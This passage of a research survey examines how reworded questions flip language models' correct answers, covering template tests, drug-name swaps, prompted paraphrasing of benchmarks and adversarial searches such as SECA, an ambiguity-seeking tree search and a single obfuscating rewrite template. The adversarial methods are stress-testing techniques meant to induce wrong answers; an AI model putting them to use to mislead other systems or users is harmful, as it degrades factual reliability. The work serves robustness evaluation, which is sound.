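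BERT-large's consistency varied widely between relations, at 92% for capitals but 44% for owners. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. Even when two patterns differed only in word order or tense, it gave the same answer just 78.7% of the time.

Some of these patterns are only rough equivalents, and Elazar and colleagues call them "quasi-paraphrases". *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a follow-up in other languages, pairs "was born in" with "is originally from". Someone born in Paris who grew up in Lyon could truthfully claim to be originally from Lyon. A loose pattern like this can make a defensible answer look like a flip, though Madagascar is wrong for Pauw under any reading of "native to".

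BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa are small, old models, so their flip rates are not estimates for current ones. Rewording still flips correct answers from newer models such as GPT-5 in *Hallucination-R1*'s tests.

### Template tests for newer models

Chat models do poorly on fill-in-the-blank statements. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) turned database facts about people's births and deaths into short-answer items. On items written by GPT-3.5, ChatGPT correctly answered 2.47% of the fill-in-the-blank statements it attempted and 19.57% of the ordinary questions it attempted. Many models declined to answer the statements or repeated the blank. A test that mixes the two formats will therefore record flips caused by format rather than wording, so it is safer to write every template as a question.

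Language models now write many of the templates. *UniArk* (2024) used language models to build a larger collection of patterns. It also measures consistency separately for correct answers, which is closer to counting flips. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* gave ChatGPT its three existing patterns for each relation and asked for two new, simple ones.

*Beyond Patching* (2026), which traces the parts of a model that produce a given answer, uses a stricter method. A language model drafted the templates, and the researchers checked each one for fluency and meaning, then edited or rejected the faulty ones. A script then filled the slots. The researchers avoided having a model paraphrase each item during the test because even strong models swap in pronouns, drop modifiers or reorder a sentence.

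Scripts also checked the templates for words that could give the answer away, such as gendered words and names of countries. This check would be useful in any test for flips. If the original question contains a hint and the rewording doesn't, the model may fail because the hint is missing.

### Replacing names and synonyms

A tester can also change only a name in the question, replacing it with another name for the same thing. Medicine suits this method because most common drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions, using name pairs that physicians had annotated. Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures are drops in average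 accuracy, so the share of correct answers that flipped may be larger.

A model needs more knowledge to handle a replaced name than a reworded sentence. "Where was Mary Ann Evans born?" has the same answer as "Where was George Eliot born?", but a model can only use what it has learned about Eliot if it has also learned that they are the same person. Missing knowledge of this kind is probably not the main problem with common drug names. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models on misleading medical requests, found that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. For rarer names, a tester can ask the model whether the two names refer to the same thing and leave out the pairs it gets wrong.

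Gallifant and colleagues suggest another cause: the benchmark questions were already in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a question containing "ibuprofen" gets less help from that memory when "Advil" replaces the word. If so, the original score was too high, and the score after the swap is a better estimate of what the model knows.

Many generic names also contain a clue because they end in a standard part that marks the class of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose the definition of each of 653 real drugs from four options. They then replaced parts of each name with invented syllables to find out which part the model relied on. For 206 drugs, or 32%, it relied mainly on the standard part. For another 250, the real name helped it little more than a completely invented one.

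*When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports the same test on Ai2's open model Olmo 3. For 12–18% of the drugs, the test attributed the model's answers to the standard part of the name. A brand name usually lacks this clue. If a model classifies ampicillin as an antibiotic but gets the brand name wrong, it may never have learned anything about ampicillin itself. This still counts as a flip, but it is poor evidence that the model had learned the fact and merely failed to produce it.

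Some pairs of names are not equivalent. Ozempic and Wegovy both contain semaglutide, but regulators approved Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. Replacing "semaglutide" with "Wegovy" in a patient's medication list adds information about why the patient probably takes it, and that can change the best answer. Replacing a brand name with its active ingredient makes a question about that ingredient trivial. The tester has to check each swap in the question where it occurs, because two names can be interchangeable in one question but not in another.

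Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, also replace medical names, but they put a different drug or disease into one of the wrong answer options. In one case, a model stopped choosing the correct answer, "blood pressure", after "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" as a wrong option. The correct answer stays the same, but the model has to compare it with a different option, so this is not a rewording.

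### Where fixed rewordings work well and where they fall short

Fixed rewordings give the tester close control over what changes. If two templates differ by one word and the model's answers differ, the cause must be either that word or random variation. Another team can also run exactly the same test years later, which is harder if the rewordings came from a model that samples its output or has since been withdrawn.

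Templates also need little human checking. Elazar and colleagues needed people to check only 328 patterns to test 26,813 facts. But a pattern that works for most subjects can fail for some. Most entries under "genre" in their database were about music, so they removed entries such as "sitcom" and "thriller" that didn't fit their patterns. "Who wrote [X]?" has a similar problem with songs, where one person may have written the words and another the music. Reading a few dozen filled-in questions for each template will catch most such cases.

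Varied rewordings are harder to generate this way. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their translation-based paraphrases with paraphrases crowd workers wrote for the same image questions. The program's top-ranked paraphrases differed from the original by 6 characters on average, while those the workers chose as their best differed by 18. One worker changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", a question for which the program found no successful rewording. Some templates also produce stilted questions. Few people would ask "*Middlemarch* is a written work by whom?", so a flip under that wording is weak evidence about ordinary use.

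Researchers write most templates without a particular model in mind and before seeing any answers. This makes the results a fairer sample of how a model handles different wordings, but it makes templates a poor way to find the model's worst failures. The learned rules of Ribeiro and colleagues are a partial exception, because the program chose them for the flips they caused in one model. Even so, each rule makes the same change wherever it applies and can't adapt to the question or to the wrong answer the model is closest to giving.

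## Rewording with a prompted language model

A language model can reword almost any question, whereas a tester using templates has to write new ones for every relation in a database. The tester prompts the model to rephrase each question without changing its meaning, discards the versions that fail an equivalence check, and asks the target model the rest. The rewriter gets no feedback on the target model's answers, so it can't search for wordings that cause errors. The resulting flip rates are therefore closer to what ordinary users would encounter than to the worst case. They also give a baseline for trained rewriters like those in *Hallucination-R1*. Benchmarks such as RoParQ use rewordings to measure how consistently models answer multiple-choice questions.

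### Writing the rewordings

Some prompts leave most of the rewording choices to the model. Lunardi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each text five times, preserve the meaning and avoid negations. They also told it to complete fragments naturally, because many benchmark questions are unfinished sentences. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one version at a time and added a hint to each request, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or adopting a casual tone.

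For mathematics problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a stricter instruction: keep every number and formula, and add or remove no conditions. A script then compares the numbers in the two versions and requests a new rewording if they differ. This check takes little compute but is crude. For the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", it would reject the valid rewording "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" because the 2 is missing, but accept "What is the value of p in 2 = 24p?", which has a different answer.

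A model asked for five rewordings of a question may return duplicates. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) prints five rewordings of a genetics item that begins "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by". Four of the five are the same sentence, "How can large triplet repeat expansions be identified?". At temperature 0, repeating a wording adds no new test, so a worst-of-5 flip rate on this item is effectively a worst-of-2 rate.

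Faghih and colleagues remove rewordings that nearly copy the original. They divide the number of words the two versions share by the number of words in the shorter one, and keep the rewording only if the result is below 0.8. The genetics rewording shares six of eight words with its original, so it would pass with a score of 0.75. All four duplicates would also pass, because the filter compares each rewording with the original and not with the other rewordings.

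Dropped details are harder to catch. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) told the rewriter to preserve all numbers, units and names, but his automatic checks required only that the output differ from the original and have at least 60% of its length. A rewording could lose a condition and still pass, and he found missing and added information when he read some of the rewordings. If three retries failed, he used the original question, which makes the measured fall in accuracy smaller.

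Most of these studies don't reword the answer options, because doing so can change the score by itself. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 8 points. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered it by about 12 points.

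### Rewording whole benchmarks

Lunardi and colleagues used their instruction to produce about 265,000 rewordings of 52,935 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their 34 target models ranged from BLOOM-560M, a very small model, to Mistral Large and included GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the rewordings. Each model answered with its most probable option number, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

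A model's answer varied across the six versions on 15% to 30% of questions, usually between just two options. Fewer than 5% of questions got three different answers, and fewer than 1% got four. Each added rewording lowered the share of questions with a consistent answer.

The researchers measured the effect on accuracy by building 1,000 random mixtures of each benchmark, using either the original wording or one of five rewordings for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the originals than on the mixtures, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The five with similar scores may include some of the weak models that seem to pick the same option number every time.

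These counts don't measure how large the falls were. MMLU has so many questions that a model's score varies by only a few tenths of a point from one mixture of wordings to the next, so even a tiny fall would be noticeable. Lunardi and colleagues don't report an average fall, but their averages give a rough range. Models answered 54% of questions correctly under the first rewording. On the originals they averaged about 59% if each benchmark counts equally, or 55% if each question does, so the average fall could be anywhere from about one point to five.

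Rewording the questions changed the models' rankings only slightly. On every benchmark, Kendall's τ between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so fewer than one pair of models in 20 changed places. This is partly because the models' average accuracies ranged widely, from 24% to 87%, and two models a percentage point apart could still change places.

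Navarro Carranza ran a much smaller test with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 300 questions from ARC-Easy and 299 from the harder ARC-Challenge at temperature 0, both as written and after the other model had reworded them once. On ARC-Easy, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral's from 84% to 74%. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's fell from 89% to 83% and Mistral's from 75% to 69%. If every rewording kept the question's meaning, at least 7% to 12% of the correct answers flipped, depending on the model and question set.

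With about 300 questions per test, the differences between these four drops could easily be chance. Each model also answered rewordings from only one rewriter, so Mistral's 10-point drop on ARC-Easy may reflect Qwen's rewordings as much as Mistral's weakness. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have partly memorized the benchmark, so that rewording broke the match with the memorized text, or that they may rely on familiar phrasing in general. He didn't check whether the questions appeared in any training data.

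### Wordings that hurt one model and spare others

Dubrovsky and colleagues wanted edits that lower one model's score without changing its competitors' scores. They used 285 MMLU questions and three models of similar size. Their more effective method, BAE, replaces words with substitutes that the older model BERT proposes, and uses the target model's probabilities to choose among them. In the selective version, the search accepts an edit only if the target model answers incorrectly and the other two answer correctly.

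When the rewording targeted Mistral-7B, that model's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. When it targeted Qwen2-7B, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74% to 47% and Mistral's from 59% to 51%, which put Qwen behind Mistral.

Some of these drops in accuracy did not come from rewording a question. The method could also edit the instructions around it, and one edit changed "Answer:" to "note". Because the researchers counted any reply without a valid option letter as wrong, some errors may be formatting errors. Other edits added out-of-place words such as "altitude" to technical questions, which may have changed their meaning. Several of the largest reported drops are also unusable as measurements because they compare accuracy on college chemistry alone with a starting score for all 57 subjects.

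The researchers also had a language model reword whole questions. It wrote five versions of each, and they kept the one that came closest to making the target model answer wrongly without changing the other models' answers. On 285 questions, the accuracy of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 81% to 75%, while Mistral's fell from 52% to 48% and Llama's from 64% to 59%. Prompting alone hardly singled out the target, even though the researchers picked the versions after seeing the answers. Training the rewriter on its best and worst attempts increased the target's drop to 10 percentage points.

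### What a fall in accuracy shows

When a model scores lower on reworded questions, it may know the facts but depend on the wording to produce them. It may instead have memorized the test items. The rewordings may also be harder to understand, or may no longer ask the same thing. Few studies ran controls that could separate these causes:

| Study | Versions per question | Trivial edits for comparison | Evidence on memorization or difficulty |
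|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 5 | None | Age of each benchmark |
| Navarro Carranza | 1 | None | None |
| Dubrovsky and colleagues | 5 (whole-sentence rewordings) | None | None |
| Faghih and colleagues | Varies, about 8 on one set | None | Changes in both directions |
| Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | 1 | None | Web exposure by subject |
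| Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench* | 3 | Added spaces, quotation marks and line breaks | None |
| Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat* | 1 | None | Comparison with 20 other models |

In some tests, much of the fall in accuracy may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the originals and averaged 89.7% across all versions, but its most common answer to each problem was right 93.6% of the time. One or two bad rewordings per problem would produce this pattern. When people judged a sample of the GSM8K pairs, they disagreed with the automatic equivalence check on 7.6%, which is in principle enough to account for the whole fall. On SimpleQA (short factual questions), they disagreed on only 3.1%, and GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

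A better rewriter may also reduce the fall in accuracy. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways: changing the words, changing the syntax, and rewriting freely. For each model, they took the fall from the most harmful type of rewording on each benchmark and averaged the six falls. Six open models lost between 0 and 1.2 points on this measure. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of Navarro Carranza's models, lost nothing, which suggests that his 7-billion-parameter rewriters caused part of the falls he measured. Romanou and colleagues explain the small falls differently, suggesting that a language model may make questions easier by putting them into standard language.

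The same researchers tested two commercial models from 2025, both since superseded. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points under the worst type of rewording and 1.87 when they padded the prompt with extra characters. Most of the open models also lost less to rewording than to a trivial edit. GPT-5, however, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 5.66 points to rewording and only 0.77 to padding, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the loss from rewording. Whether GPT-5 would lose as much with more reasoning is unknown.

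A rewriter's style can favor some target models over others. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions for six models. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points and Llama-3.3-70B's fell by 13.6, but GPT-4o's rose by 8.9. The sample is too small to prove that GPT-4o does better on its own phrasing. There may also have been a problem in collecting the answers, since DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing.

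Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the falls in accuracy as evidence of memorization, partly because the largest were in law and ethics. Those results come from a harsher rewording, in which GPT-4o described people and things instead of naming them, so the tested model needed extra knowledge to identify them. To estimate exposure, they searched the web for nine other questions per subject. They matched ethics with philosophy, where six of the nine turned up online, and law partly with accounting. Science and mathematics had the highest exposure of any category, yet mathematics had one of the smallest falls. Lunardi and colleagues looked for a similar link and found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. However, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, with only six benchmarks.

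Dekoninck and colleagues designed a more careful test. They use a set of other models to learn what score on the original benchmark normally goes with a given score on the reworded one, and then compute

δ = S(original) − H(S(reworded))

where S is a model's score and H is the curve fitted to the other models. Suppose models that score 70% on the rewordings usually score 73% on the originals. The three points reflect harder phrasing. A model that scores 70% and 85% has another 12 points to explain, and memorized wording is a likely reason.

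On four benchmarks, none of the 20 comparison models showed a significant excess of this kind. The method can miss memorization that all the models share, but it works on heavy contamination. When the researchers deliberately trained 46 models on test questions, it detected 89% of those models. On GSM8K, the models it missed had trained on the questions for only one pass through the data, or had trained on reworded copies.

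Memorization can raise a model's score even when the questions are reworded, so a model that passes a rewording test may still have seen the answers. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K was about 8 points higher than its results on newly generated problems would predict, although rewording the GSM8K problems had revealed nothing unusual. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU.

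Models may also have memorized too few questions for rewording to cause large falls in accuracy. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) classifies 6.5% to 7.0% of MMLU questions as memorized by three 7-billion-parameter models. Even if rewording made a model miss all of them, its accuracy would fall by at most 7 percentage points. Most of these questions were relatively simple, so the models could probably have answered many of them without memorization. Larger models may well memorize more.

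Comparing public questions with private ones would test the memorization explanation more directly. *None of the Others* (2025) makes this comparison, but it changes the answer options. Scores dropped by 57% on average on MMLU and by 50% on a private set of exam questions. Models had probably never seen the private questions, so memorization can explain only a small part of that drop. None of the rewording studies in the table included private questions.

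A model can also favor the original wording without having memorized the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* compares models trained on the same documents in different languages or phrasings. Under standard scoring, their scores still differed by more than two points, so familiarity with a style of writing was enough to affect the results.

The best evidence that a model's knowledge depends on wording is that rewording also corrects wrong answers. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original SimpleQA questions and 38.4% by majority vote across versions. But it lost 11.3% of its correct answers and gained correct answers to 7.2% of the other questions, about four points of accuracy in each direction. Of the questions it first answered correctly, 34% received a different grade under at least one version. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the only cause, because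 a model that had only memorized the original wording should lose correct answers and not gain them. Near ties between possible answers could also produce changes in both directions, and the study didn't test trivial edits, which could have ruled them out.

When questions were reworded, GPT-4o declined to answer some that it had otherwise answered correctly. It answered 19.8% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and 17.4% across all versions, but its share of wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 19.1%, because it declined to answer more often. A multiple-choice test that forces the model to pick an option would not show this change.

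## Searching for the rewording that fails

A search uses the target model's answers to guide later rewordings, whereas a tester who simply prompts a language model for five rewordings gets all five without that feedback. In a search, a rewriter proposes several versions of the original question, and the tester scores each one by how close it brings the target model to a wrong answer. The tester then has the rewriter reword the best versions, and repeats this until the target model fails or the budget runs out.

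### What the tester can see of the target model

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can calculate how changing each token would shift the output probabilities. Greedy Coordinate Gradient works this way, but it produced mostly gibberish in tests by Liang and colleagues. With gray-box access, the tester sees the probabilities of the output tokens but not the weights. With black-box access, the tester sees only the answer.

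With gray-box access, a tester can see from the model's probabilities whether a rewording brings it closer to a wrong answer, even before the answer changes. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of a wrong option from 0.20 to 0.25, while the correct option stays well ahead. At temperature 0 the model answers both versions correctly, so the answers alone don't reveal the difference. At temperature 1.0 the tester could count wrong answers, but would need roughly 1,100 answers to each version to detect the difference reliably. Reading the probabilities directly takes only one request per version.

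A tester who can't see the target model's output probabilities needs another way to score rewordings. Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA, the search method of Liang and colleagues, to questions that come with a document, and built a gray-box and a black-box version. The gray-box version looks for rewordings that raise the probability of the reply "Unable to answer". The black-box version has a language model grade each reply on five yes-or-no criteria and keeps the rewording with the worst grade. The two versions ran on different target models, so the results don't show how much access to probabilities helps. But the choice of score probably affects the kind of failure a search finds. The target model declined to answer or hedged in 56% of the gray-box version's successes and 23% of the black-box version's.

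### How SECA works

SECA, short for Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks, is a gray-box search for multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues state the task as a constrained optimization problem, which in slightly simplified notation is:

maximize log P(y* | x), subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ R

Here x₀ is the original question, x is a rewording, and y* is the letter of the most probable wrong option. E is 1 if the rewording passes the equivalence check and 0 if it fails, and R is the set of everything the rewriter can produce. The logarithm makes the numbers easier to handle but doesn't change which rewording is best.

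The second condition is meant to keep the rewordings readable. Liang and colleagues assume that a language model told to rephrase a question will write normal English, so the search has no separate test for fluency. They measured fluency afterwards and found the rewordings about as fluent as the original questions.

The rewriter is GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It is given the question, the options and the correct answer. The program assembles each instruction at random from lists of verbs, styles and task names so that the rewriter doesn't keep producing the same sentence. One instruction might be to write a "nuanced" restatement, and the next an "expressive" paraphrase.

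The larger GPT-4.1 mini checks equivalence. It compares each rewording with the original question rather than the version it came from, which limits the drift that can build up over many small changes. Because this model costs more, the program sends it only the rewordings that score higher than the best one so far.

The search starts with a pool of three copies of the original question. In each round, the rewriter produces three versions of every question in the pool, nine in all, which are scored using the target model's probabilities. Rewordings that beat the current best and pass the check join the pool, and the top three questions in the pool go on to the next round. The search runs for at most 30 rounds, so the rewriter can produce up to 270 versions of one question.

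Here is one round of the search on the algebra question from the start of the report, with invented probabilities and a pool of only two wordings for brevity. When asked the original question, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", the model gives the wrong option, 8, a probability of 0.20. When asked "Which value of p makes 24 = 2p true?", it gives 8 a probability of 0.25, so this wording is the best so far.

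| Reworded from | New version | Probability of 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | If 24 = 2p, what is p? | 0.15 | Dropped |
| Original | What number does p stand for in 24 = 2p? | 0.22 | Dropped |
| Original | If 24 is three times p, what is p? | 0.90 | Fails the equivalence check |
| Best so far | For which p does 24 equal 2p? | 0.24 | Dropped |
| Best so far | Which number p gives 24 when doubled? | 0.31 | Kept |
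| Best so far | If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 0.50 | Kept as the new best |

The second version scores higher than the question it came from, but the program drops it because its score isn't above 0.25. The third has the highest score because 8 is its correct answer, so the search would choose it if there were no equivalence check. The next round starts from the last two versions.

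The best score can never fall, but the search can get stuck. If a version scores only 0.22 but one of its rewordings would have scored 0.80, the program will never test that rewording.

The wording can also drift despite the check. In one of the published searches, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" turned into "Which wild species is the ancestor of maize?" and, several versions later, into "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" That version drops "wild" and adds "historical", an odd description of teosinte, which still grows in Mexico.

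### SECA's results beside the unchanged question

Liang and colleagues tested SECA on their 347 filtered MMLU questions. The search returns one rewording per question, which the target model apparently then answered up to 30 times at temperature 1.0. An attempt succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged to be false or to misrepresent the question.

The result is therefore not a worst-of-30 flip rate, which would require 30 different rewordings. It is the share of questions for which one carefully selected rewording produced at least one failure in 30 answers. The right control is the original question, also asked 30 times. For three models, Liang and colleagues report both figures on subsets of 218 questions:

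| Target model | Original question, 30 tries | Rewording found by SECA, 30 tries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 17.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 26.7 points |

The figure in the SECA column is more than twice as high for Llama-3-8B as for Qwen, but Llama-3-8B failed on most of the questions without any rewording. SECA added more failures for Qwen, which also had more questions left to fail on. Of the questions that each model did not fail on in their original wording, SECA produced a failure on at least 62% for Llama-3-3B, 49% for Llama-3-8B and 30% for Qwen.

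The standard errors are between two and three points, so chance can't explain these differences. For many questions, SECA found a wording that was more likely than the original to produce a wrong answer.

A single try shows the difference in likelihood more clearly, because 30 tries will turn up even rare errors. Liang and colleagues publish the single-try and 30-try rates for all seven target models by subject. The averages below weight the 16 subjects equally, so they differ somewhat from the figures above.

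| Target model | Original, 1 try | SECA, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

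SECA looks much more effective against Llama-2-13B than against GPT-4o mini with 30 tries, but less effective with one. Most of the rewordings that eventually made Llama-2-13B fail were ones it usually answered correctly, whereas those that worked on GPT-4o mini tended to work repeatedly. The single-try results are the relevant ones for a user who asks once. The older but larger GPT-4, tested on the first 30% of the questions, resembles GPT-4o mini. Its failure rate rose from about 1% to 29% with one try and from 6% to 34% with 30.

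For GPT-4o mini, SECA raised the log-probability of the wrong letter by an average of 4.8 to 12.5, depending on the subject, multiplying its probability by at least 100. For Llama-3-8B, the multiplier was only about 3 to 9. GPT-4o mini still failed less often because its wrong options started out with almost no probability. For example, if a wrong option's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the model will still almost always answer correctly.

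Liang and colleagues compared SECA only with the original questions and with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed. SECA can try 270 rewordings, and an unguided rewriter that produced 270 versions would also find some that lead the model to a wrong answer.

Some of the successes may also come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Liang and colleagues report that none of the final rewordings failed the equivalence check, but this was bound to happen because the same model had already screened them during the search. In a separate sample of rewordings that the check had accepted, one human judge rejected roughly a quarter and another rejected roughly a third. The share could be higher among SECA's final choices, because a rewording that changes the correct answer scores very well if the check accepts it.

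Running SECA against one model on 100 questions takes 8 to 16 hours of GPU time. Liang and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and leave those to future work. These rates are therefore weak evidence about the current leading models.

### A tree search that looks for ambiguity

A later black-box method includes the unguided comparison that SECA lacks. In *Dive into Ambiguity*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from 128 commonsense questions, each with a correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. Their program builds a tree with the original question at the root, and each branch leads to a rewording of the question before it. At every step, the program takes the most promising question from a queue, generates five rewordings and ranks them. It queries the target model at temperature 0 and allows up to 20 attempts per question.

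The design borrows from A*, a classic method for finding the shortest route through a network. A* ranks each point by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the distance already traveled and h is an estimate of the distance left. If h never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find the shortest route. That guarantee doesn't carry over, because nobody can say in advance how many edits will make a model fail. What remains is a search that always expands the version with the lowest estimated cost.

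Wang, Huang and colleagues tried several estimates. One counts edits to the original question. Two others use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The first of these measures how far a rewording lies from the center of a group of paraphrases, and the second how far the model's answer lies from the chosen wrong answer. A fourth version combines all three measures. For the baseline, they replaced the center of the paraphrases with a random point, so the ranking carried no useful information. These are the success rates after 20 attempts:

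| Ranking based on | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random point | 18.0% | 23.4% | 53.1% | 46.1% |
| Number of edits | 22.7% | 26.6% | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| Distance from other paraphrases | 22.7% | 25.8% | 58.6% | 43.8% |
| Distance from the wrong answer | 27.3% | 25.8% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
| All three combined | 21.1% | 26.6% | 58.6% | 49.2% |

Only the last two rankings use the target model's answers. On GPT-4.1, the answer-based ranking beat the random one by 9.3 points, or 12 of the 128 questions. On the other models in the table, the best ranking beat the random one by 3 to 6 points, and for Llama-2-13B the answer-based ranking did slightly worse than random. After only five attempts, the random ranking also led on GPT-4.1, 14.1% to 12.5%. Most of the successes came from generating many rewordings, and feedback from the target model added a modest amount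 at most.

This may understate how much feedback can help SECA, since a probability carries more information than an answer's embedding. Two correct answers with the same wording have the same embedding, even if the model came closer to giving a different answer in one case than in the other.

The rewriting itself made a bigger difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues use three levels:

- At level 1, one model rewrites the question with some ambiguity and mild indirection.
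- At level 2, two versions go to another model, which combines the most ambiguous and indirect parts of both.
- At level 3, several models rewrite the question, borrow each other's tricks, and merge the results into a version that is more ambiguous still.

The program chooses between the levels according to how varied the current rewordings are, measured by γ, their average distance from their center in the embedding space. The researchers argue that γ tends to shrink as the search goes on, because repeated rewriting settles into similar phrasing. Their proof nearly assumes its conclusion, since it takes for granted that each step pulls the rewordings closer together, apart from small disturbances.

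The simplest schedule gives the three levels weights of γ, 1 − |2γ − 1| and 1 − γ. When γ is 0.8, the weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so level 1 is the most likely choice. When γ has fallen to 0.2, the order reverses and level 3 is the most likely.

With this schedule, the success rate on GPT-4.1 after 20 attempts was 39.8%. A second schedule, with a quadratic formula, also reached 39.8%, although its formula as printed does the opposite and favors level 1 as γ falls. Using level 3, the heaviest rewriting, every time worked best, at 41.4%. The timing of the levels therefore seems to matter little on GPT-4.1. Using only level 3 also took more calls to language models, about 540 per question for 20 attempts, compared with about 470 for the two schedules.

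These rates can't be read as flip rates, because Wang, Huang and colleagues don't describe removing the questions that a model originally got wrong. Some of the successes may be questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. This could matter most for the smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 43.8% of the questions within five attempts even with the random ranking, and there is no failure rate on the original questions to compare this with.

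The larger problem is meaning. The formal goal is to find any prompt x for which a grader marks the model's answer F(x) as wrong:

V(F(x), y*) = 1

In this formula, y* is the correct answer to the original question, but x doesn't have to ask the same question. Suppose the original question asks for the capital of Chile. "What is the capital of Peru?" would satisfy the formula if the model answered "Lima".

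To preserve the question's meaning, the program extracts its subject, main action and intent, and instructs the rewriters to keep them. If a rewording changes the meaning, a model revises it. But the revision prompt instructs the model to keep the new structure and style, and the researchers don't report how many rewordings were equivalent in the end.

Searching for ambiguous rewordings also conflicts with the idea of a flip, which requires the question to keep its meaning. Suppose "Which country has the largest area?" is reworded as "Which nation is bigger than all the others?" A model that answers "India" may have taken "bigger" to mean population. The grader would record an error, but the answer is defensible. This rewording should fail SECA's conditions because it doesn't entail the original question.

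Wang, Huang and colleagues found similar evidence when they had a language model label the tricks used in successful prompts. The labels included over-elaboration, rhetorical framing and presupposition, which usually adds something the original question didn't assert. Giving the rewriters one label as a hint raised the average success rate after 20 attempts from 28.9% to 62.9%. Five labels raised it only to 31.8%, and ten to 43.4%. The researchers attribute this erratic pattern to overlapping hints.

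### The Illusionist's Prompt: a harmful template without a search

Testers can also skip the search and put what they know about difficult wording into one instruction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, had GPT-4o rewrite each question using a single template, without any information about the target model's answers. The template's six guidelines are based on earlier findings that models make more factual errors on questions that are hard to read, informal or abstract.

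Two guidelines make the question harder to read by complicating its syntax and changing its word order. Two more introduce unusual forms, such as rhetorical questions, inversions and rare grammatical patterns. The last two make the wording less concrete by replacing terms with synonyms, metaphors, emojis or "1337" spellings (digits in place of letters) and by adding emojis around the punctuation.

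Wang and colleagues rewrote the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and had GPT-4o score the level of hallucination in each answer from 0 to 10. They then repeated the test with five methods that are meant to make models more factual:

- TruthX edits the model's internal representations in a direction associated with true answers.
- ICD trains a deliberately less factual copy of the model and steers the original away from the copy's predictions.
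- Multi-agent debate has several models compare and revise their answers.
- HonestLLM tells the model to analyze the confusing or unanswerable parts of a question first.
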